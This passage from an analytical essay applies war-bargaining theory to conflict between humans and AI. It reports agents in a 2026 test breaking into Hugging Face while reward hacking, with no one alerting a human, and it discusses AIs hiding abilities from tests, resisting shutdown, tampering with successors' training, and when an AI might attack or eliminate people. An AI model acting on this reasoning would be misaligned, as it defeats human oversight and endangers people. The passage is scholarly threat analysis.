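*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint using a different format, in which eight models were given written scenarios and each was asked for a single recommendation. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both no escalation (58 percent) and nuclear use (1.9 percent).

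GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games but almost never recommended them in Jensen and colleagues' study. The obvious difference is that Payne's players were in a long contest that one side had to win, and they could lose by refusing to escalate.

The models' answers also depended on the wording of the scenario, though less than on the country in it. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when North Korea was making the decision, compared with 10 percent when it was the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other models. When the same prompt was repeated five times, all five answers matched in only 43 percent of cases. In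 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

Whether models compromise also depends on whether the answer format allows it. When they could only cooperate or refuse on arms control, GLM-4.7 refused in 72 percent of answers and Gemini in 69 percent. Jensen and colleagues then reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 14 of the 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed conditional cooperation. This is some evidence that models will look for a deal when they can describe one in their own words. It fits poorly with Payne's games, where the listed options included concessions and no model chose one.

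The models in these studies spoke for a state. A quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which suggests that the models were partly reproducing descriptions of each country's doctrine in their training data. Because the models had no stake of their own in the outcome, the results are better evidence about the advice an AI might give a government than about what it would do to protect itself.

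### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a conflict that nobody had staged. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' written reasoning on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact with one another and about 700 of these joined the attack.

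Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to sort the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. About 60 percent of the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score their work, or to obtain its code. Roughly 30 percent mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the sorting in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to distinguish.

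OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. It describes the incident as *reward hacking*, or earning a good score in a way that the designers of a test did not intend. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to go beyond what they were allowed to do. Both investigations describe systems that were trying to pass a test. The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents could have submitted answers they had already worked out. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read through their work and disqualify cheats.

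Self-preservation explains very little of this. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One that still had a large budget left hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By the standard of the decision rule that is sensible, since an agent convinced that it has already failed has little left to protect. (Ending a run does not delete the model, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds.)

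The people at Hugging Face weren't a threat to the agents either. They ran a company that might hold something useful, which makes them closer to the passive obstacle of the first section. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, the agents whose reactions the investigators quote decided to wait or told the others that their credentials no longer worked. One of them attributed the problem to maintenance or heavy traffic. The agents may not have noticed that anybody was opposing them, so it's hard to learn much about retaliation from their reactions.

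The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But these concerns seldom changed what the agents did, and the investigators found no attempt to alert a human.

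OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent during one of the main model's training runs. As in the experiments, the same model could be reckless or fairly well behaved depending on its surroundings. OpenAI found that its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

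### How much of this carries over to a superintelligence?

Some of these systems ignored orders or harmed other people's property while pursuing goals as modest as solving a list of maths problems or getting a good test score. This supports the claim that an AI doesn't need a fanatical goal to come into conflict with humans. It also counts against the hope, which titotal's argument about training encourages, that developers will have eliminated such conduct by punishing it in training before it matters. In OpenAI's case, training had rewarded some of this conduct.

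There is a large gap between this behaviour and removing humanity. Thorstad points out that an AI may have many goals. Staying switched on might help with one of them but still be a poor choice overall if the AI also cares about human wellbeing or what people want. Catastrophe would ruin many goals, so a model that disobeys over a maths problem might well stop when lives are at stake. The closest thing to evidence against this is the case of the trapped executive in Anthropic's study, which the researchers had to contrive.

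There is some reason to worry that small misdeeds can lead to more serious ones. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a 2025 experiment in which models learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks and went on to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Learning to cheat changed the models' character, even though nobody had threatened them. If this happens in more capable systems, a model that starts by cheating to pass tests may develop harmful motives beyond passing them.

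The experiments are least informative about the patient AI described in the previous section, because it would pass every test in which it expected to lose. The models that failed were impulsive. To detect a patient one, researchers would have to vary the chance of success as well as the threat, and check whether a model that accepts shutdown when resistance would probably fail still accepts it when resistance would probably succeed. The test would work only if the model believed it had a real chance of success, and a superintelligence would be much harder to fool about that than the models of 2025.

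## How dangerous could humans be to a superintelligence?

People could cut off a superintelligence's electricity and computing power, retrain or replace it, attack it with weapons, or build another superintelligence to oppose it. Most of these dangers would shrink as the AI's lead over humans grew, but the danger of a rival superintelligence might not. An AI that feared a rival could protect itself by killing or monitoring the people who might build one.

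### What humans could do

An AI runs on chips in data centres, and at present people make the chips, generate the electricity and repair the buildings. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls for an "off switch" for advanced AI, under which governments would track the hardware, confine AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. It warns that shutting AI down will become more costly as the economy comes to rely on it. Greenblatt also sees a technical difficulty, because a remote switch has to respond to a human signal that the AI has no way of blocking.

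Cutting off supplies works only while the AI needs people to provide them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* measures this dependence by the share of its productivity an AI would keep if people stopped supporting it. A strike or a blackout is a serious threat to an AI that would keep only 20 percent, but an AI with its own power stations, chip factories and repair robots would keep all of its productivity.

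Retraining an AI requires access to the machines it runs on. If the AI has copied itself to computers elsewhere, its developers can alter only the copies they still control. They can train a successor, but they cannot replace the escaped copies with it.

Weapons might stay useful for longer, since a missile can hit a data centre. MIRI suggests picturing a superintelligence, at the very least, as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than humans, or about two hundred years of thought a week. It compares fighting such an opponent to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. The comparison assumes that the AI has had time to turn its ideas into equipment, and MIRI concedes that the need for experiments would keep technology from advancing ten thousand times faster.

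Even weapons that still work would matter less as the AI expanded. Destroying ten data centres would cripple an AI that had twenty, but not one that had a million. The damage humans can do as a fraction of the AI's output, γ, therefore falls towards zero unless their ability to do damage grows as fast as that output.

### A rival superintelligence

Soares expects people to remain a danger to a superintelligence, even if they stand no chance on their own, because they could build a second one as capable as the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching for each attempt, since people would do their best to evade surveillance. He thinks it would also be easier than building infrastructure that could withstand whatever superintelligence they produced next, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. MIRI similarly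 expects that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all rivals for good would probably take it.

Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. Carl Shulman added that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. He thought the guards would need few resources compared with the energy that keeps the people alive, because the AI would be using the same secure machines everywhere else in its society.

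Rough arithmetic supports them if the AI has spread beyond the Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts. If each person's guards used ten times as much, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or about one 50-trillionth of the sun's output. But that is more than twice the electricity the world generates today, so an AI that still relied on existing power stations would not have enough power to guard everyone.

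Such an AI might not need to watch every person, because people would need a great deal of computing power to build a rival. MIRI itself wants governments to prevent superintelligence through a worldwide ban and tight control of the hardware. If humans could enforce such a ban on one another, an AI that controlled the chip factories and data centres should be able to enforce one too. Soares could answer that the AI would have to enforce its ban for as long as people existed, and that better methods might let people build a rival with less and less hardware. Even so, the danger from a rival looks greatest early on, when another company may already be training one and the first AI does not yet control the world's chips.

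### Elimination or guarding

Soares and Christiano are partly answering different questions. Soares says his post is about an AI that does not care about humans at all. Christiano thinks the real issue is whether an AI would care a tiny amount, since sparing people would cost so little. One comparison covers both cases. Let *E* be the cost to the AI of eliminating people, *G* the cost of guarding them, and *K* the most it would give up to spare them. Both costs include the risk that the plan fails. The AI guards people if

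*G* − *E* < *K*

For an indifferent AI, *K* is zero, so it chooses whichever option sets back its goals less. Soares only has to show that elimination would set them back even slightly less than the alternative, while Christiano only has to show that the difference is smaller than *K*.

The table uses invented numbers. Guards use 1,000 more units of resources than elimination does. If the guards fail, the AI loses everything, a risk that elimination doesn't carry. The AI would give up a millionth of its resources to spare people.

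| AI's resources | Chance that guarding fails | Extra cost of guarding | Most the AI would pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 | Eliminate |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a billion | 2,000 | 1 million | Guard |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 1 million | Eliminate |

An indifferent AI would choose elimination in every row. If the AI valued sparing humans at a millionth of its resources, it would still choose elimination with a million units, but it would spare them with a trillion, provided that the guards are reliable. Growing richer does not make up for unreliable guards, because a richer AI also has more to lose.

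Christiano's estimate is therefore less generous than it first appears. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and argues that most people and societies would be willing to spend a much larger share of theirs on goals such as preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. But the remaining risk in his estimate could be as high as a billionth. If serious trouble meant losing everything, the AI would have to value human survival at up to a billionth of its resources, the equivalent of $100,000 a year. That is still a tiny sum for a civilisation, so his conclusion holds, but it depends much more on how reliable the guards are than on their upkeep.

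An AI with a satiable goal has resources to spare, so the upkeep would hardly matter to it and it would want the safer option. The table favours elimination because it counts elimination as risk-free, but a war could go wrong and survivors might retaliate. If the AI already has reliable defences around everything it needs, attacking people could be the riskier choice, and even an indifferent AI would leave them alive.

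Whether *K* would be above zero depends on the AI's values. Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build a version of them that it likes better. Christiano replies that an AI could care a bit about the civilisation that created it in many ways, and that he knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules them out. If the AI instead slightly disliked humans, *K* would be negative, and it might kill them even when guarding them took fewer resources.

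Guarding people would still leave them under permanent supervision. The guards Shulman describes could also run a "retirement home" for humans and control the technology there.

### Would weak humans be worth attacking?

The opposing view is that the same imbalance of power favors peace, because humans who cannot threaten an AI give it no reason to attack them. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people and can pursue their goals openly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* credits him with the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and he expects AIs with unintended goals to join society and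 campaign for legal rights. An AI that could outperform people at every job could grow rich by selling its work, and once it owned most of the world's property, it would have an interest in protecting property law.

The decision rule partly supports this view. The AI with modest aims values a future free of threats at 100. If its chance of being shut down is only 1 in 100,000 per period, it values peace at 99.9, so even certain victory would gain it just 0.1. It would keep the peace if attacking meant losing more than a tenth of what it receives in a single period. The weakness in the argument is that the AI would also lose less by attacking when humans are less dangerous. An AI that could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself might do so to remove even a tiny danger, unless it had some concern for people or worried about how others would react.

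Being harmless also does not protect people from the AI's other motives. Horses were never a threat to farmers, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and cars replaced them. Barnett's argument is strongest if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* accepts that people would lose nothing in that case when cooperation ended.

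The economist Joshua Gans questions whether people would threaten a superintelligence. He argues that AI is so valuable to people that they are not slowing it down. As long as it stays that valuable, they have no reason to destroy it, so it has no reason to fear them. He concludes that an AI would kill people for its own safety only after it had stopped being economically valuable to them.

Gans's point is a reason to doubt that people would generally want to shut AI down, but profit can also make people more dangerous to a particular AI. A company that earns a fortune from one superintelligence has a strong incentive to build a better one and retire the first, and its competitors have an incentive to build their own, even if no one is hostile to the original AI. A few people who disagreed with the majority could also pose a threat if they had enough computing power.

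Besides prosperity, people may also want the ability to correct an AI, and an AI with goals of its own has reason to resist correction. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* calculates how much an AI that held nearly all the bargaining power would have to care about people to accept correction. Suppose that control over the AI accounts for a fifth of what people value, that no amount of prosperity would compensate for losing it, and that the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If full control led people to correct the AI 10 percent of the time, it would have to give their wellbeing at least a third of the weight in its own decisions. If they corrected it 80 percent of the time, it would have to give their wellbeing at least four-fifths. The exact numbers depend on how one measures each side's wellbeing, but under any of these measures, the AI must care more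 about people to accept more effective oversight.

### Three stages of relative power

At first, an AI is too weak to win a conflict with humans. People can do it great harm, and it can do little except obey or appear to obey. If it knows that people would halt any highly capable AI, it also has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means no harm. In the same paper's model, an AI benefits from hiding if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. For example, if continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 80 percent of AIs that hide, an AI will hide as long as it loses less than 20 by doing so. Humans therefore might not know when an AI has become strong enough to win.

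If humans and AIs were roughly equal in power, either side could win. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers only this stage, which he calls a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities. He thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no more need to think strategically about humans than people do about an anthill they step on. As the gap in power widens, the stronger side's losses from conflict fall towards zero. In the middle, AIs could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks, and chemical or biological terrorism, but they would have to consider how humans might respond.

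A group of AIs could reach parity with humans by learning to cooperate, without any one of them becoming more capable. Goldstein describes AIs that first go on strike at the companies that use their labour, then pool money for research, and eventually fund police forces strong enough to hold off a small state.

Christiano thinks weaker AIs are especially likely to kill large numbers of people in a conflict with humanity. They might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might have no other way to be sure that people were not a danger. A very powerful AI would have gentler options that take almost no effort. Greenblatt's takeover scenarios follow a similar pattern. In one, AIs that are fast and well coordinated, but not far beyond human ability, escape and release biological weapons. In another, people willingly hand over more and more of the economy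 while the AIs wait. By the time humans become an obstacle, the AIs may control so many robots and armies that resistance would be pointless and they would have little need to kill anyone to win.

An AI that used biological weapons to kill most people would also lose the workers who keep its machines running, unless it already had robots or enough loyal humans to replace them. Humans are therefore most at risk of being killed as an obstacle when an AI can do without them but they can still hurt it. There may be no such period, because the AI could become safe from attack while it still needed human workers and so had a reason to keep them alive.

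An AI with overwhelming superiority would no longer have to think of people as opponents. One reader of Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the forum post that introduced his paper, had always pictured an AI catastrophe as more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival one could negotiate with. Goldstein's anthill analogy explains why theories of strategy would be of little use at this stage, but not whether the ants would survive. People rarely destroy anthills out of fear. They usually do it by accident or to build something. MIRI expects an AI too powerful to see humans as a threat to destroy us for similar reasons, and thinks the heat and waste from its industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

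### Attacking before replacement

An AI that expects to grow stronger has good reason to wait for the last of these stages. But Greenblatt points out that its developers may soon replace it with a newer model that has different goals, and the newer model would then get the better opportunity. He lists other reasons to act early: other AIs might move first, people might become alarmed or make progress in safety research, and the AI might be impatient. People have a similar incentive to act before the balance shifts. They would halt an AI's development if they expected the more powerful version to leave them worse off, which gives the AI another reason not to wait.

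The AI with modest aims shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of winning now and would have a 90 percent chance if it waited one period. Attacking puts only its own future at risk, and it places no value on what its successor would do. It should attack now if its chance of being replaced in the meantime is above about 34 percent. If it is certain to be replaced after this period, it gains only one more unit of resources from peace, and it would attack if its chance of winning were above 1 percent.

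An AI with odds that poor would nearly always fail. Replacing models quickly could therefore make attacks more frequent but less likely to succeed, and it would expose some AIs that would otherwise have waited until they could win. Greenblatt hopes people can use this to make AIs choose between acting early, at the risk of being caught, and continuing to do useful work while safety measures improve. A failed attempt would give researchers something to study and might persuade others that the danger was real. He worries, though, that people would explain away any attempt that did no serious damage, and an attempt at rough parity might do great damage even if it failed.

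An AI facing replacement could also try to make its successor share its goals. Greenblatt thinks that AIs which do much of the work at an AI company could do this by secretly tampering with the next model's training. An AI that succeeded would lose little by being retired, so it would not need to attack while it was weak. Its successor could wait for better odds.

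## If war wastes resources, why would the two sides not make a deal?

An AI that could fight humans for a share of the world's resources could also bargain for one. The decision rule compares only attacking and leaving things as they are, so it leaves out anything humans might offer to prevent an attack. Political scientists face a similar problem when they explain wars between states. Every war destroys something, which leaves less to divide. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that can foresee this loss do not agree on a division instead of fighting.

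Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a bargain they both preferred, not only that one side expected to gain from fighting.

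### The bargaining range

Goldstein applies this reasoning to humans and AIs of roughly equal power. Let the disputed resources add up to 1. If the two sides fight, the AI wins with probability *p*, fighting destroys a share *d* of the resources, and the winner takes the rest.

War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI, so it will accept any share above that. War is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans, and they will accept any division that leaves them more. The AI's share therefore has to stay below 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which equals *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, lies between these two limits, and its width is *d*. Peace gives the two sides exactly as much to share out as the war would have destroyed. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the smallest share humans would accept for themselves.)

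If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of all resources, both sides prefer a deal to war when it gives the AI between 40 and 60 percent. If the AI instead has a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only a thousandth of the resources, that range shrinks to between 98.9 and 99.0 percent. Humans then get about 1 percent under any such deal, and avoiding war saves almost nothing.

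One percent of the resources could still be plenty for people if those resources include most of the solar system. The greater danger is that a minor inconvenience could outweigh the small saving from avoiding war. If the AI thinks that leaving people in place carries even a 0.2 percent risk of losing everything, perhaps to a rival superintelligence, it prefers war to any deal humans would accept.

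Slantchev (2014) points out in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. In this model, humans with no chance of winning could get at most *d*. He also shows that an unfair starting point does not by itself lead to war. If an AI with even odds receives only 0.10 of the resources, it would rather fight, but humans would rather raise its share to 0.40 than fight.

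An AI with a satiable goal is much easier to satisfy. Suppose 10 percent of the resources would satisfy it completely, and its satisfaction rises in proportion up to that point. With an even chance of winning a war, it would settle for 5 percent. Even if each side were certain of winning, the AI would want 10 percent and humans would demand 80 percent, leaving 10 percent unclaimed. But the AI may also want safety from shutdown, which humans can provide only by restraining themselves for years to come.

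### Disagreement about who would win

The range assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Suppose instead that the AI puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, while humans put the AI's chance at 40 percent. With *d* at 0.2, the AI demands at least 0.56 and humans will concede at most 0.52, so no deal is possible. In general, no deal exists if the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than *d*/(1 − *d*).

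| Share destroyed by war | Largest disagreement that leaves room for a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 50% | 100 percentage points |

If a war would destroy half of everything, there is room for a deal even when both sides are sure they would win. If the AI could win with hardly any damage, even a slight disagreement about the odds of winning could rule out a deal. Disagreement has this effect only when the two sides are too optimistic about their chances. As Slantchev notes, if the AI thinks it is weaker than humans believe it to be, humans will offer it more than it would have demanded.

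Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. An AI's scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into odds of winning a war, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. The two sides might fight over computer networks instead of territory, at speeds that people cannot follow. Some human weapons, such as germs and gas, would not work against software. These uncertainties might leave both sides equally unsure, so Goldstein also gives reasons for their errors to differ. The two sides may analyse the same evidence in different ways, and people who cannot imagine an AI as anything but a docile servant will assume that they would win.

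Neither side can convince the other of its strength just by stating it, because both gain by exaggerating. Sometimes the stronger side also has reason to hide its strength. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50 percent. By the formula above, that disagreement would prevent a deal unless war destroyed about a third of what was at stake. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They couldn't persuade the Russians by saying so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

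An AI that had found a way into a country's military networks could prove its strength by showing the way in, but the country would then close it. Slantchev describes a similar problem for China in 1950, when it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. Revealing them would probably have deterred the American advance, but it might instead have invited an air attack on the troops. American officials saw no sign of preparations and concluded that China would stay out, so their forces went north.

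Such misunderstandings could arise even if a superintelligence reasoned perfectly, because it would be dealing with people who do not. Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, and that each should also learn from the other's refusal to back down. If a well-informed opponent is willing to fight, it is probably stronger than it looked. But he knew of no clear case of leaders lowering their estimate of their own chances for this reason.

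Fighting can eventually correct the mistake. Slantchev explains that each battle reveals something about the true balance of power, and that most wars end in a settlement once the two sides' expectations are close enough. This works only if both sides survive the fighting. Both might learn something useful from a border clash between an AI's drones and an army, but an engineered pandemic would leave humans little chance to use what they had learned.

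### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

Perfect information would not remove every obstacle to a deal. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide today and another to divide later. A war today would decide how both units are divided and destroy 20 percent of each. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning today, but because the AI is improving, their chance will later fall to 10 percent.

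War today is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to humans. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most 1 today. Later it can give them as little as 0.08, because war would then be worth no more than that to them. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, which is less than war, so they attack.

Both sides would do better than war under a treaty that gave humans everything today and 0.2 later. The treaty would be worth 1.20 to humans and 0.80 to the AI, which would accept it because war is worth only 0.48 to it. But once the AI had grown stronger, it could cut the humans' later share to 0.08, and they would have no good response. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot trust the other to keep it. The result is a *preventive war*, started by a party that expects to be weaker later.

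Fearon stresses that a declining power fights because of the peace it would otherwise have to accept. The humans in the example fight for this reason, not because they fear an attack or misjudge the AI's motives. So humans could start a war against an AI that would never have started one. An AI that foresaw this would have reason to strike first, as Goldstein points out.

The example depends on the AI dictating the later terms. If humans could dictate them, the AI would settle for 0.72, leaving humans 0.28. Peace would then be worth 1.28 to humans, and they would not attack. But if a third period follows at the later odds, humans would attack whoever dictates the terms, because war is worth 1.68 to them and peace is worth at most 1.56.

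The general result in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) is that peace breaks down if what the rising side could expect to get by fighting increases, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together would save by avoiding war. In the three-period example, what the AI could get by fighting rises by 0.72, which exceeds the 0.60 that peace would save. If the parties are very patient and their interaction has no fixed end, a single permanent rise in the AI's chance of winning leads to war if it is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*). The same limit applies to disagreement, so if war would destroy 20 percent, an expected rise of 25 percentage points is as harmful as a disagreement of that size.

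Goldstein thinks such shifts are likely with AI because more data and computing power make systems predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to improve AIs. He proposes limits on how fast capabilities grow and on AIs improving other AIs. In the model, such a limit helps if it keeps the expected rise small enough for a deal to be possible.

Peace would also be more likely if the AI had limited aims. If it never wants more than 0.3 of the resources in either period, humans can expect 1.40 from peace and have no reason to attack. But humans would have to know this about the AI, and an ambitious AI has a strong incentive, while it is weak, to claim that its aims are limited.

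A particular AI can also be the declining side, like the model awaiting replacement in the previous section. It also faces a commitment problem, because a company's promise to preserve it or respect its goals is hard to enforce once its successor is running.

### Bargaining over power itself

Goldstein identifies two disputes that would be especially hard to settle, one over whether an AI may improve itself and the other over whether humans keep an off switch. Any concession in either dispute would also change who would win a later conflict. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited amount would shift some power to the AI.

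Powell's analysis suggests that an AI's self-improvement may be easier to negotiate over than Goldstein expects. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. As long as small concessions change the odds only slightly, the states never fight. One side gives ground repeatedly, and each time it keeps just enough that war would be no better for it. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. An AI could acquire computing power in small instalments, though war would become possible if one instalment suddenly gave it a new ability. But even without a war, humans would be losing their position step by step and could end up permanently disempowered.

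An off switch is harder to hand over gradually. If it cannot be shared, the two sides could draw lots for it, each with the same odds of winning as in a war. Powell shows that both would prefer this to fighting, since they would face the same odds without the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to honour the draw.

The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, because the victim would be dead. Suppose that whichever side struck first, humans or an AI, would win 65 percent of the time, and that war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side would then demand at least 52 percent of the resources in return for not attacking, and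 the two demands add up to 104 percent. Cyberattacks might well give such an advantage. However, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was unavoidable.

Keeping the peace can also use up resources. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate how two states might fight even if neither is growing stronger. If an AI spent 15 percent of all resources on guarding against humans, and humans spent 10 percent on guarding against it, at least one patient side would do better to fight a war that destroyed only 20 percent. This is most likely while the two are roughly equal, since an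 AI with vast resources could guard itself with a small share of them.

### Why limits on fighting may fail

If a war begins, the two sides still have a common interest in keeping it limited. They might, for instance, spare cities or avoid certain weapons. Goldstein models this choice as a *stag hunt*, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not.

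| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1 each | humans 0.3, AI 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | humans 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

Restraint is a side's better choice only if it thinks the other side is more than 50 percent likely to show restraint too. Goldstein, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that enemies get this confidence from *focal points*, limits so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them. Examples are a coastline and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such limits usually work because both sides have the same thing to lose, as when one country spares the other's cities in the hope of saving its own.

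An AI might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. It might also run in data centres inside human cities, so that people could not attack it without killing other people. Goldstein suggests making the two sides' positions more symmetrical, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if the city were attacked.

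Fearon doubts that a stag hunt can explain why wars begin, since two states that wanted only to coordinate could talk to each other. Powell also calls it a weak explanation. Their objection applies less to Goldstein, who uses the game to explain how wars escalate. Talking would not be enough if there were no limit that both sides could recognise and benefit from.

The lack of limits should make war less likely to begin. In Goldstein's table, a limited war between equals destroys a fifth of the resources, and a total war destroys four-fifths. If both sides expect total war, the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Missing focal points are therefore a reason to expect fewer but far deadlier wars, which is not very reassuring when the concern is extinction.

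Goldstein may also overstate how unfamiliar human conventions would be to an AI. Language models learn these conventions from human writing, though Payne's simulated crises suggest that they may not respect the limits they have learned.

### Could AIs make better promises than states?

Governments cannot prove what they intend to do in ten years. But an AI is software, so it could in principle let humans examine it, run copies of it in tests, or alter it so that it keeps its word. If this worked, it could remove both the disagreement about strength and the doubt about whether promises will be kept.

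Inspecting an AI before making a deal with it would currently reveal too little, because developers cannot determine a trained system's goals that way. A dishonest AI could also offer a harmless copy for inspection while another version ran elsewhere. Even complete knowledge of the AI's goals might not be enough, because Fearon's commitment problem can arise even between parties that understand each other perfectly. Humans would have to find an AI that valued keeping promises, or one that wanted so little that it had nothing to gain by breaking them.

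An AI may find it easier to prove that it has given up power. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. In the balance-of-power politics of earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let others take compensating gains. An AI could similarly leave chip factories and power stations under human control, which people can count more easily than they can verify its intentions. Suppose the AI in the earlier example accepted limits that gave it a 50 percent chance of winning later instead of 90 percent. Its chance would then rise by 20 percentage points instead of 60, and a deal would be possible even over a long future.

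That arrangement would leave the AI exposed to shutdown, so humans would also have to make a promise it could believe. They may be worse at this than the AI. Voters replace governments, companies change owners, and nobody can inspect a future president's source code. Better verification of AIs would solve only half of the problem. (Whether legal rights or the power to retaliate could make human promises more credible is the subject of the next section.)

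### Who would be making the deal?

The model has two players, but humanity has no single government and AIs may not have one either. Goldstein replies that AIs would not need a government to go to war. His analysis is meant to cover a lone superintelligence, a swarm of identical systems, or a corporation of different ones. A war could also be an uprising inside existing countries, in which scattered AIs disrupt human government without much central control.

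A war with scattered AIs is more plausible than a bargain with them. They could do great harm, but a treaty needs somebody who can make the others comply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated well enough to break in, but many of the agents in contact with them did not take part. Humans have the same problem, since a laboratory elsewhere could ignore an agreement signed in Washington.

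Leaders may also gain from a war that their own side would be better off avoiding. Powell models a state with two factions, and the same reasoning applies easily to AIs. Suppose one AI leads the others and takes 90 percent of whatever they obtain, while a rival AI gets the rest. In peacetime the leader has an even chance of losing its position to the rival, but victory in a war would secure it. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.2, the AIs as a group would accept any share above 0.40. The leader would demand at least 0.72, but humans will not concede more than 0.60. Human politicians could have similar motives. Goldstein suggests that when AIs displace many workers, leaders might find a war on AIs a convenient diversion.

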